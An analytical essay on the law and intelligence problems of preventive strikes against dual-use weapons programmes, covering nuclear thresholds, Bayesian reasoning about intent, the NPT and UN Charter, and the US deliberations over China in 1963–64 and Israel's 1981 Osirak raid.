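# Preventive action against dual-use programmes on the basis of assessed intent

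## What it means to act early, and what the law starts from

Governments sometimes use force to stop another state's technology programme before it has produced a weapon, because they judge that it will. This is usually called preventive action, a term that covers sabotage and compulsion as well as bombing. The United States considered such action against China in 1963–64 but decided not to take it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007. The United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Some writers now propose preventive action against a rival state that tries to build AI far more capable than people.

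Nearly all the targets are dual-use, meaning they can serve civilian and weapons purposes with largely the same equipment, materials and people. Gas centrifuges, the standard example, spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains that the same machines can produce fuel for power stations or material for a bomb. A heavy-water reactor can make medical isotopes while plutonium builds up in its fuel. A pesticide factory has much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents. A government may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or destroy a civilian industry and kill the people who work in it if it acts on suspicion.

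### From material to weapon

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. To enrich uranium, a plant converts ore concentrate into gas, and centrifuges enrich the gas in stages. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Most of the enrichment work is done at the low levels, so a state that already holds uranium at 20% or 60% needs relatively little further effort to reach weapons grade. Plutonium is produced in a reactor and is then chemically separated from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

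Either way, engineers must then turn the material into metal, shape it into a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly and fast enough to start the chain reaction. To use the weapon in war, they must also make it small and sturdy enough for a missile or an aircraft to carry.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes and measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These amounts allow for processing losses.

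Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against the common reading of the significant quantity as the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values by a factor of about eight, to around 1 kg for plutonium. The IAEA has practical reasons to resist lower values, so the figure everyone relies on for the first threshold is partly a budget decision. Inspectors time their visits so that a state cannot remove a significant quantity between two of them, and Moore reckons that halving the plutonium value would roughly double the inspections, for an agency that is already short of money.

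How long the remaining steps take depends on what one assumes the state has already done. The IAEA estimates that converting highly enriched uranium or plutonium metal into weapon components takes seven to ten days. It estimates one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that every facility exists and that engineers have rehearsed the process with substitute materials and built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The agency uses these worst-case assumptions because it wants its inspectors to arrive in time.

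American estimates for Iran start from what analysts believe Iran could do, and they separate breakout time from the time needed for weaponisation. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Weaponisation is the work of turning that material into a working, deliverable device. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade. By May 2025, after the United States had left the agreement and Iran had expanded its enrichment, the Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service. Estimates of weaponisation time had changed much less. In April 2022 a State Department official put it at about a year, and in March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said "several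 months" without giving his assumptions.

A headline reading "Iran is a week from a bomb" confuses breakout time, which is the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, with the time needed to build one. Breakout time has limits even as a measure of material. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Officials liked breakout time in the negotiations because it gave them a number to bargain over.

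Governments can set the threshold at which a programme becomes a weapon at different stages. There is a good practical case for setting it at the material, because enrichment plants and reactors are large, they sit in known places and inspectors visit them, whereas the finished metal for a core would fit in the boot of a car. A government could instead wait for a device, but weapon design and explosives testing take place in small buildings and look like ordinary military research. It could wait for a means of delivery, though missiles also carry conventional warheads, or it could wait until a leader orders a bomb. An earlier threshold gives a government more time to act, but also leads it to stop more programmes that would never have produced a weapon. Two governments that set the threshold at different stages can agree on every technical fact about a programme and still disagree about whether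 it has become a weapon.

### What a programme can do and what it is for

Centrifuges, kilograms and months describe capability, while intent concerns what the leaders mean to do with it and whether they have made up their minds. The IAEA deliberately keeps intent out of its planning. When it maps the technically plausible routes by which a state could acquire one significant quantity, the exercise "does not involve judgements about a State's intention" to follow any of them. Intelligence services do have to assess intent, because the political leaders they serve want to know what the programme is for.

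Hedging makes the question especially hard. A hedging state builds the ability to make a weapon but puts off deciding whether to make one. It may want to deter others by being close to a weapon, to have a bargaining chip in negotiations, or to be prepared if its region becomes more dangerous in ten years' time. It builds most of what a state determined to have a weapon would build, and it may also be secretive if it expects an attack. Even the best intelligence cannot reveal a decision that nobody has made. A decision that has been made may not last either, because leaders can die or change their minds, including in response to being bombed.

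Because judgements of intent rest on such uneven evidence, American intelligence analysts attach a confidence level to them. High confidence means that the analysts have good information, usually from several sources, or that the question permits a firm answer, but it does not mean certainty. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or comes from sources the analysts have reason to doubt. Confidence is separate from likelihood. An analyst can write that a state is "probably" seeking a weapon and hold that view with low confidence, so a minister who remembers only "probably" will not know how weak the evidence is.

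### How little dual-use evidence proves

A small calculation shows why extensive evidence about a programme can leave its purpose uncertain. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real country.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that a state is seeking a weapon and 70% that it is only hedging. Satellite pictures then show a large new enrichment plant. Weapon-seekers build such plants 90% of the time, and hedgers build them 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of weapons intent is the share of all such sightings that come from weapon-seekers:

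(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 36%

The plant is alarming and expensive, but it has moved the estimate by only six points. Its weight as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 90 to 70, and its size matters only if it changes that ratio.

Now suppose that the analyst instead learns of something with hardly any civilian use, such as a test of an explosive lens shaped for a nuclear core. Say that such evidence turns up for 50% of weapon-seekers and 5% of hedgers:

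(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.15 ÷ 0.185 ≈ 81%

This evidence is much less common, and one piece of it is as strong as about nine independent pieces of the first sort. Independent pieces are also hard to find. A plant, the power line that feeds it and the purchase orders for its parts are largely evidence of the same fact, and an analyst who multiplies them as if they were independent will become certain without enough evidence.

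If some hedgers in the example do weapons research as part of their hedge, or if forgers supply some of the documents, the evidence might turn up for 20% of hedgers instead of 5%. The 81% estimate would then fall to about 52%. Analysts who report low confidence should be warning readers about roughly this kind of error.

A lack of evidence is ambiguous too. If the analyst looks for weapon-specific evidence and finds none, the probability drops from 30% to about 18%. But if weapon-seekers hide their work so well that the evidence surfaces only 10% of the time, finding none lowers the estimate only to 29%. An analyst who expects deception will therefore learn little from a clean inspection. This is reasonable up to a point, beyond which no observation could count in the suspect's favour.

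The assessment also depends on the starting figure. An analyst who starts at 60% and sees an enrichment plant ends at about 66%, while a colleague who starts at 30% and sees the same plant ends at 36%. Neither has made a mistake. Dual-use evidence is too weak to bring their estimates together, so most of their disagreement comes from their starting figures.

### Peaceful use and manufacture

International law on nuclear programmes also depends on purpose, so it has the same difficulty. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises in Article II not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, and accepts IAEA safeguards under Article III. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right"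 to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that states comply with the treaty's ban on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* interprets the right as also conditional on safeguards, which would leave a secret programme unprotected.

The treaty does not define "manufacture". The closest thing to a definition is a statement that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, gave to the Senate in July 1968, which the Congressional Research Service reprints. Foster thought a comprehensive definition impossible and proposed a test of purpose instead. Under this test, facts showing that an activity was aimed at acquiring a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Examples included building a prototype or producing components that could only be used in such a device. Neither enriching uranium nor stockpiling fissionable material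 for a peaceful programme would in itself be a breach, so long as both were under safeguards. On this reading, a state may lawfully develop much of what it needs to build a bomb.

James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008) that on Foster's view the treaty permits almost anything short of building a weapon, provided that the work is under safeguards and the intent is peaceful. Acton thinks intent is impossible to determine in practice. The US State Department was more optimistic in 2005, when it concluded from "the totality of the facts" that Iran had breached Article II. Those facts included the secrecy, the procurement channels and the lack of a good economic reason for the programme. The Congressional Research Service notes that not all experts accept inferring a breach from apparent intentions in this way. The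 worked example gives the doubters some support, because secrecy and poor economics are what one would expect from many hedgers as well as from a weapon-seeker.

Safeguards avoid part of the problem of judging intent by tracking nuclear material. Inspectors compare a state's records with what they can measure, seal and film. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA counts it as diversion if a state removes material from peaceful activities to make explosives "or for purposes unknown", so the agency need not prove that anyone wanted a bomb. If the state has also accepted the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. That conclusion is based on where the material is and whether there are signs of hidden work, and is not a forecast of what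 the state will do later.

The arrangement has gaps that a patient government could use. A state may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, once it has agreed terms with the agency. It may also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. That notice gives ample warning if weaponisation would take a year, but it is no help if the breakout time is a week, because the material can be ready long before the notice runs out.

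Even if inspectors find a violation, the treaty has no procedure for declaring a party in breach, and it gives other parties no right to enforce it by bombing. The IAEA's board can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council.

### When states may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. This rule has two accepted exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council at once.

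Read literally, Article 51 would make a government wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence. Most lawyers, and governments including the United States, accept that a state may act slightly sooner, and they base this on an incident much older than the Charter. In 1837 British troops set fire to the American steamer *Caroline* in American waters and killed a US citizen, according to the University of Alabama Press. The ship had been supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain must show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle and argued that the raid had met it.

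In *The Law of the Day*, the legal scholar Craig Forcese finds three requirements in Webster's words: the response must be necessary, it must be proportionate ("nothing unreasonable or excessive"), and the attack must be imminent. Forcese adds that Webster was combining older ideas, and that earlier standards for defensive war were often much looser. The *Caroline* test gets its authority from how later lawyers and governments interpreted and used it. Still, it is a strange source for a rule about enrichment plants, because the threat in that case was a boat already in use.

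Necessity is a separate constraint on the use of force. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), a critique of the US legal case for the 2026 war on Iran, interprets "no choice of means" as a duty to exhaust peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy, before using force. It also explains why owning a dangerous weapon does not by itself justify an attack. The International Court of Justice, in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, declined to treat mere possession as an unlawful threat. If a finished arsenal does not justify force without an imminent attack, it is hard to see how a half-built capability could.

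A state acts pre-emptively when it strikes to stop an attack it believes is about to happen, for example by destroying missiles being readied for launch. It acts preventively when it strikes against a danger it expects to arise later. After the invasion of Iraq, a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General took up this distinction in *A more secure world* (2004). The panel accepted action against an imminent attack if no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. Its example of the hard case was the acquisition of "nuclear weapons-making capability" with allegedly hostile intent, which fairly describes almost every programme that states have attacked preventively.

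The argument for allowing preventive force is that a nuclear attack would be so destructive that no government can responsibly wait until one is imminent, and that an early strike may do less harm than a later one, for instance by destroying a reactor before it contains radioactive fuel. The panel replied that letting one state decide alone would mean letting every state do so, and that a government with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can identify a threat to the peace, impose sanctions and, if those fail, authorise force, which the panel held it may do long before a threat becomes imminent. If the Council refuses, there is still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, because a preventive case by definition concerns a threat that is not yet imminent.

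The weak point in that reply is "by definition", because an attack may be years away when the last chance to stop the programme is only weeks away, for instance if the centrifuges are about to be moved under a mountain. Some lawyers therefore measure imminence by the "last window of opportunity" for defence instead of by the date of the attack. The Council's record also weakens the panel's argument. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a refusal may reflect an alliance rather than the evidence. The panel itself conceded that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive.

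Even so, the permissive view has not become law. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, reviews it in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) and finds that only a handful of states and experts would drop the requirement that an attack be reasonably close. He also finds no accepted right of "forcible counterproliferation". Silence or expressions of understanding after a raid do not create one. Under the broad reading, a government would still need persuasive evidence that the adversary can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has at least taken concrete steps to prepare one, and that only force would stop it.

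The United Nations panel asked for something similar even when the Council approves the use of force and its legality is not in doubt. It wanted credible evidence of the threat, covering "both capability and specific intent", and it wanted military action to be the only reasonable response. It also wanted the Council to ask whether the action had a reasonable chance of working, and whether its consequences were likely to be worse than those of doing nothing. A government with pictures of an enrichment plant can usually show capability. Evidence of specific intent is rarer, and the government will often have to decide without it.

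## China, 1963–64: a strike considered and rejected

In January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait, Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale effort to build nuclear weapons. The next year he told the Communist Party's Politburo that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. American officials knew little about the programme's progress, but they did not doubt that it was meant to produce weapons. They argued about how much a Chinese bomb would change, and whether stopping it was worth the risk of a war.

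Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the debate over a strike. The title comes from a planning meeting in late 1963, where officials discussed how to stop China's nuclear programme before it could test a weapon.

### Kennedy looks to Moscow

In January 1963 President John F. Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be ready to act unless China agreed to stop. Kennedy had not yet received a thorough study of the consequences of a Chinese bomb. William Foster, the arms control chief who later gave the Senate his test for "manufacture", remembered the president thinking aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities.

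Kennedy hoped for Soviet help. Moscow had begun withdrawing its nuclear aid to China in 1959, and the two governments were now quarrelling openly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave him a military reason to want a partner. In April 1963 they listed ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban, from propaganda to blockade, sabotage, air attack and a tactical nuclear weapon on a "selected" target. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate and might not keep a promise made under threat. But the Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and China quickly giving in on the test ban.

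A Pentagon official drafted a paper that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint US–Soviet air strikes. At a White House meeting in June, Foster said that with Soviet help the Chinese could be handled even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) quotes the remark from the journal of the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Kennedy was even willing to consider giving up a planned NATO missile force, which Moscow disliked because it would give West Germany a part in decisions about nuclear weapons.

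In July 1963 Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty and told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or would accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He could hardly plot against another communist state while his own colleagues worried about the split with China, and he told Harriman that the bomb would make China more restrained because countries without such weapons shout loudest.

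Historians disagree about whether "action" meant a military strike or anything definite at all. Bundy wrote in 1988 that it was all talk, with no serious planning. The record of events after Harriman's return makes that hard to accept.

### Bombers and commandos

On 31 July 1963 William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack that would damage and delay the Chinese programme as much as possible. The plan they finished in December required so many bombing sorties that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Their civilian superiors seem to have ignored the proposal.

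Taiwan's government, which still hoped to retake the mainland, offered another way. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the leader's son and security chief, proposed a commando raid, with the Americans supplying transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men that far inland without losing the planes. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba, which he said had rested more on hope than on realistic appraisal. McCone and Chiang nevertheless agreed to set up a joint planning group. That autumn a Taiwanese crew tried and failed to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over a suspected reactor at Baotou. The Americans wanted to know whether the reactor was running, because they would not bomb it if it was.

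### Robert Johnson's case for leaving it alone

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, wrote the first careful study, *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (October 1963). He argued that a Chinese bomb would not, for the indefinite future, "alter the real relations of power" in Asia.

Robert Johnson first argued that American forces could destroy China as a modern state, while for many years China could reach only American bases and allies in Asia. A Chinese first strike would therefore be close to suicide, and the only direct military use of the weapons would be to deter an attack on the mainland. Early Chinese bombers and missiles would also be easy to hit, so in a crisis China's leaders would have to worry that their new weapons had made them a more tempting target. Johnson added that China had so far been careful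 in its use of force, despite its revolutionary rhetoric.

He did expect trouble. China might probe with small military moves to see whether the bomb had weakened American resolve, and its neighbours might feel pressure to accommodate it. But he thought the United States could manage this by reassuring its allies, keeping conventional forces ready, and not treating the test as a catastrophe. This approach could work even if China remained hostile, as long as its leaders could be deterred.

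In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (April 1964), Robert Johnson accepted that a strike would have benefits, above all by removing India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, but he saw problems with each method. American bombers could put the known sites out of action without nuclear weapons, but there might be undiscovered sites. Taiwan had no serious bombing force, and nobody would believe that it had acted alone. There were no agents in China who could do the job. A hundred parachuted saboteurs might overrun one plant and wreck key equipment before they were killed, but China would then guard the other plants more heavily, so the teams would probably have to hit every site at once.

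A successful attack would delay China's programme by "perhaps four to five" years, after which the United States would face the same decision in worse circumstances. A longer delay would require destroying the research laboratories, which photographs could not identify, and probably killing the scientists and engineers, which would be even harder to justify. If the bombers missed a plant and China later tested a weapon, the United States would have suffered the full political damage of an attack that failed.

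Robert Johnson wrote more about political justification than law, but he still faced the legal problem that no treaty forbade China to build a bomb. He considered whether Washington could negotiate agreements that created a presumption against any new nuclear power, and then enforce them. France would probably refuse to join, the Soviet Union would not want to single out China, and agreed economic sanctions would imply that military ones were not allowed. Time was also short, because once China had tested a bomb it would look like an established nuclear power. China did test early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

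He concluded that the capability did not justify actions with "great political costs or high military risks". He thought attacking the facilities would be easier to justify as a response to major Chinese aggression, but he considered such aggression unlikely. He judged covert attack the least bad option and preferred to keep even that in reserve.

### The wrong material and the wrong date

Robert Johnson had more reason to worry about gaps in the intelligence than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, because the other nuclear powers had started with it and a first bomb needs less of it than of enriched uranium. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed the heavily guarded complex at Baotou. It resembled a French plutonium site, so the analysts concluded that it contained a plutonium reactor. It was actually a fuel plant that made a uranium compound used in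 enrichment.

American officials also knew about a plant at Lanzhou, built to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas is pumped through a long series of porous barriers. They estimated that the building had room for about 1,800 stages, but weapons-grade material required about 4,000. In a 1963 study, Robert Johnson estimated that the plant would be completed in 1966 at the earliest. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

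In August 1964 satellite photographs of Lop Nur, in western China, showed a tower and positions for instruments. A special national intelligence estimate of 26 August identified Lop Nur as a nuclear test site that could be ready within two months. But it put the test "sometime after the end of 1964", because the supposed reactor at Baotou could not have made enough plutonium before mid-1965. The analysts found it odd to prepare a test site with nothing to test, and suggested that its remoteness might explain the early start.

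Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, expected a test soon. He doubted that anyone would put up the tower otherwise, and he had read an agent's report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. Two outside nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA that its plutonium assumption was wrong. On 15 October, the day before China tested, the CIA dropped its August judgement and forecast a test within six to eight months.

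Immediately after the test, US officials still assumed that China's bomb had used plutonium. On 17 October McCone told the president how two reactors might have supplied the material, and said he did not expect the Lanzhou enrichment plant to operate for two to three years, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*. Within days, radioactive debris showed that the bomb had used uranium-235. In early November State Department analysts still could not explain where China had got the uranium-235.

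The tower was strong evidence because it had few innocent explanations. The analysts discounted it because of a plutonium calculation that was sound if its first step was correct. Their error also bears on the idea of waiting for the last window of opportunity. Chinese workers had made the first nuclear components in April and assembled a complete device at another site, Jiuquan, on 19 August. Bombing Baotou and Lanzhou in September would probably have delayed the second bomb but left the first intact.

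### The decision of September 1964

Lyndon Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. By the following September he was running for election as the candidate of peace and trying to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. On 15 September 1964 his main advisers, including McCone and Bundy, met at the State Department. They preferred to let the Chinese nuclear test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking China's nuclear facilities if the United States and China were already fighting, and wanted to approach Moscow again. Johnson approved this position the same day.

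Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who indicated that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. It is hard to say how much Robert Johnson's work influenced the decision. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had sent the president a short summary in the spring, but Burr and Richelson could not establish whether the president ever saw the full paper on direct action. The election and Vietnam might have been reason enough to reject a strike.

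### The argument for striking

Two days after the president's decision, at a planning lunch where not everyone knew of it, Henry Rowen of the Defense Department made the best surviving case for an attack. He accepted that China would have few weapons for years and would not suddenly start wars, but he objected that everyone was thinking about the short run. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb 15 years earlier, and the growth of Soviet power had since transformed American defence policy and spending. In another 15 years, he argued, China might have crude intercontinental missiles. He added that India could go nuclear in about a year and that China might give the technology to others. Rowen thought that a limited conventional raid on two installations would delay China's programme by two to five years, and that the Soviets would privately approve.

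Robert Johnson replied that China was far less advanced than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that countries such as Israel would make their own decisions whatever happened to China. His colleagues asked whether an American raid would encourage Egypt to bomb Israel's reactor. They also told Rowen that he had combined the best case for the strike with the worst case for doing nothing, and he agreed.

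The biggest difficulty is that, by Rowen's own numbers, the United States would have needed at least three raids, and perhaps seven, against a country that would be digging deeper each time. He put the danger 15 years ahead and expected each raid to delay it by two to five years. A single raid made sense only if something else was likely to change during the delay. Rowen thought the delay valuable in itself, but the record of the lunch does not show how he would have used it.

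George Rathjens, an arms control official, criticised the Johnson study on different grounds that December. He argued that comparing total destruction was misleading, because the United States would suffer far more than China from losing its two or three largest cities. He also thought the study gave too little weight to the effect on other countries' nuclear plans. Both points are fair, and a China that could never win a nuclear war might still make an American president hesitate.

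### What China did with the bomb

On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The test caused no panic in Asia outside Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack before China could deliver its weapons. China did not set out to conquer its neighbours, and within a decade an American president was pursuing better relations with it. Burr and Richelson conclude that forecasts that China would be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done much more harm than good.

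The first conclusion is well supported. Mao talked carelessly about nuclear war, and the analysts who gave more weight to his conduct than to his speeches predicted China's behaviour more accurately. They made their predictions in advance, so this is more than hindsight. But they had predicted caution under American deterrence, and China's behaviour cannot show how it would have acted without that deterrence. One country's restraint also cannot show that feared capabilities usually prove tolerable. Later researchers have turned to statistical studies of many programmes to examine that question.

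The second conclusion depends on what would have happened after a strike, which nobody observed. China might have retaliated against Taiwan, or said nothing and rebuilt. Some of Rowen's longer-term predictions were fairly accurate. China flew an intercontinental missile at full range in 1980, about when he had said it could. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and China later helped Pakistan's weapons programme. These were harmful consequences of a Chinese bomb, but a raid in 1964 would not necessarily have prevented them, since Rowen himself estimated that China would have been back at work by 1969.

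In August 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities. It never attacked them, and it is still unclear whether it meant the threat.

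## Iraq, 1981: the bombing of the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s flew across Jordan and Saudi Arabia and bombed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had never run. The attack lasted less than two minutes. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025). Supporters of later strikes have often cited the raid as proof that preventive action works. Nobody disputes that it destroyed its target with very little force, but there is disagreement about what Iraq would have done with the reactor otherwise.

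### What France sold Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and already had a small Soviet reactor. Around the end of 1974 it began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight weapons a year. France would not supply one, but in 1975 it agreed to sell a research reactor of its Osiris design, which the French called Osirak and the Iraqis called Tammuz. Osirak would have produced no electricity. Scientists use such reactors to test how materials hold up under neutron bombardment.

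The reactor's fuel was uranium enriched to 93%, which is weapons grade. In the late 1970s, France tried to switch Iraq to Caramel, a substitute it had developed that was enriched to only about 7% and was useless as the core of a bomb. Iraq refused. Caramel was not yet on the market, so France kept to the original contract and delivered about 12 kg of the 93% fuel in 1980.

Twelve days after the raid, Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, described two ways to get bomb material from such a reactor at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Iraq could have extracted the highly enriched uranium from the fuel or used the reactor's neutrons to make plutonium.

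Stealing the fuel would have been simple, but inspectors counted the fuel elements and checked for dummies, and Eklund thought they would easily notice a theft. The 12 kg contained about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity. Three French physicists, in a memorandum that Israel quoted to the Council, claimed that Iraq already had enough for two bombs. If they were counting only the French fuel, each bomb would have had to work with less than 6 kg, which seems optimistic for a first attempt. Their argument that detection might not help much was stronger, because a government that seized the fuel would still have it after the inspectors objected.

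Making plutonium would have taken longer. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and 93% enriched fuel contains hardly any uranium-238. To produce a useful amount, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor core with a "blanket" of natural or depleted uranium, remove the irradiated pieces, and reprocess them. It might have done the reprocessing in "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, which Italy had sold it.

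*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor would have yielded. Iraqi scientists estimated about 2 kg a year, the French about 4 kg and the Israelis about 8 kg. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb, Iraq would have needed between one and four years of operation to produce enough for one. The Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years for a single warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

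Much of this disagreement probably depends on whether the estimates assume a uranium blanket around the reactor core. In 1983 the CIA estimated that the reactor could produce 1 kg of plutonium a year without a blanket and as much as 10 kg with one, but it strongly believed that Iraq would have difficulty building a blanket without the IAEA or the French finding out. Eklund put the upper limit with a blanket at around 8 kg, and said that an inspector would see the blanket just by looking.

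### Would anyone have noticed?

Reiter gives several reasons to think Iraq would have struggled to produce plutonium for a bomb at Osirak undetected. Making enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, each about a metre long and weighing up to 20 kg, in and out of the reactor pool. The reactor would also have used more fuel than normal research required, and France, the supplier, would have noticed the extra demand and could have stopped deliveries. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. The IAEA would probably have installed cameras before start-up, and its inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks.

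The French physicists were less confident in the inspectors. They expected only three or four routine visits a year, all announced in advance, and pointed out that Iraq could reject any inspector it disliked. Inspectors could examine only what Iraq had declared, so they would miss a separation plant hidden elsewhere. In November 1980, early in its war with Iran, Iraq had kept the inspectors out altogether. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, and some French technicians had stayed on site throughout, but the episode showed that Iraq could refuse inspections for months without much consequence.

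The French technicians therefore mattered more than the inspectors, but Reiter says in a note that the contract obliged Iraq to let the technicians inspect the site only until 1989. After that, the main protection would have been France's control of the fuel.

One of Reiter's weaker arguments is that a switch to Caramel fuel would have made plutonium production harder. Caramel would have removed the risk that Iraq would steal bomb-grade fuel, but most of the plutonium would have come from the blanket, and the French physicists said a blanket would work with either fuel.

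### Israel's evidence and its deadline

Israel had tried other methods first. It asked France and the United States to stop the project, without success. In April 1979 Israeli agents bombed the reactor core in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, but only damaged it. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme.

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, set out the evidence of Iraq's purpose as a series of questions. He asked why Iraq had first requested a reactor suited to making plutonium, and why it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when Caramel fuel would do. He also asked why a country with so much oil wanted nuclear energy at all, why it had bought equipment for separating plutonium, and why it was stockpiling natural uranium before it had built any power reactors. He quoted an unnamed IAEA official who had told the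 *New York Times* that many of Iraq's activities "made sense only on" the assumption that it wanted a bomb one day.

Some of these points are weak. Mexico's delegate answered the point about oil by saying that oil producers were as entitled as anyone to prepare for other sources of energy. A state that only wanted the option of building a weapon would also have bought hot cells and stockpiled uranium. Iraq's original request for a gas-graphite reactor is better evidence, because it had much less civilian reason to want one. The best evidence is a public statement in September 1975 by Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, who called the purchase from France "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". He may have been boasting, but governments rarely get such a clear statement of an adversary's intent.

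Israel was less careful with some of its other claims. It said it had destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres under the reactor, and later corrected this to four metres. Eklund replied that inspectors knew the space well. It housed the machinery for the control rods, and its ceiling was a thick concrete slab lined with steel, so nobody could have made plutonium there.

The date of the attack depended on a separate argument about radiation. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said that bombing the reactor once it was running would spread fallout over Baghdad, so Israel had to act before start-up. This is an unusually clear case of the "last window of opportunity". Even on Israel's own figures, Iraq would have had to run the reactor for about a year to make enough plutonium for one bomb, but Israel seemed about to lose the chance to stop it without harming a city. Richard Wilson, an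 American physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, disputed the claim about fallout. Even if the claim was right, it shows only that bombing in June 1981 was better than bombing later, not that Israel had to bomb at all.

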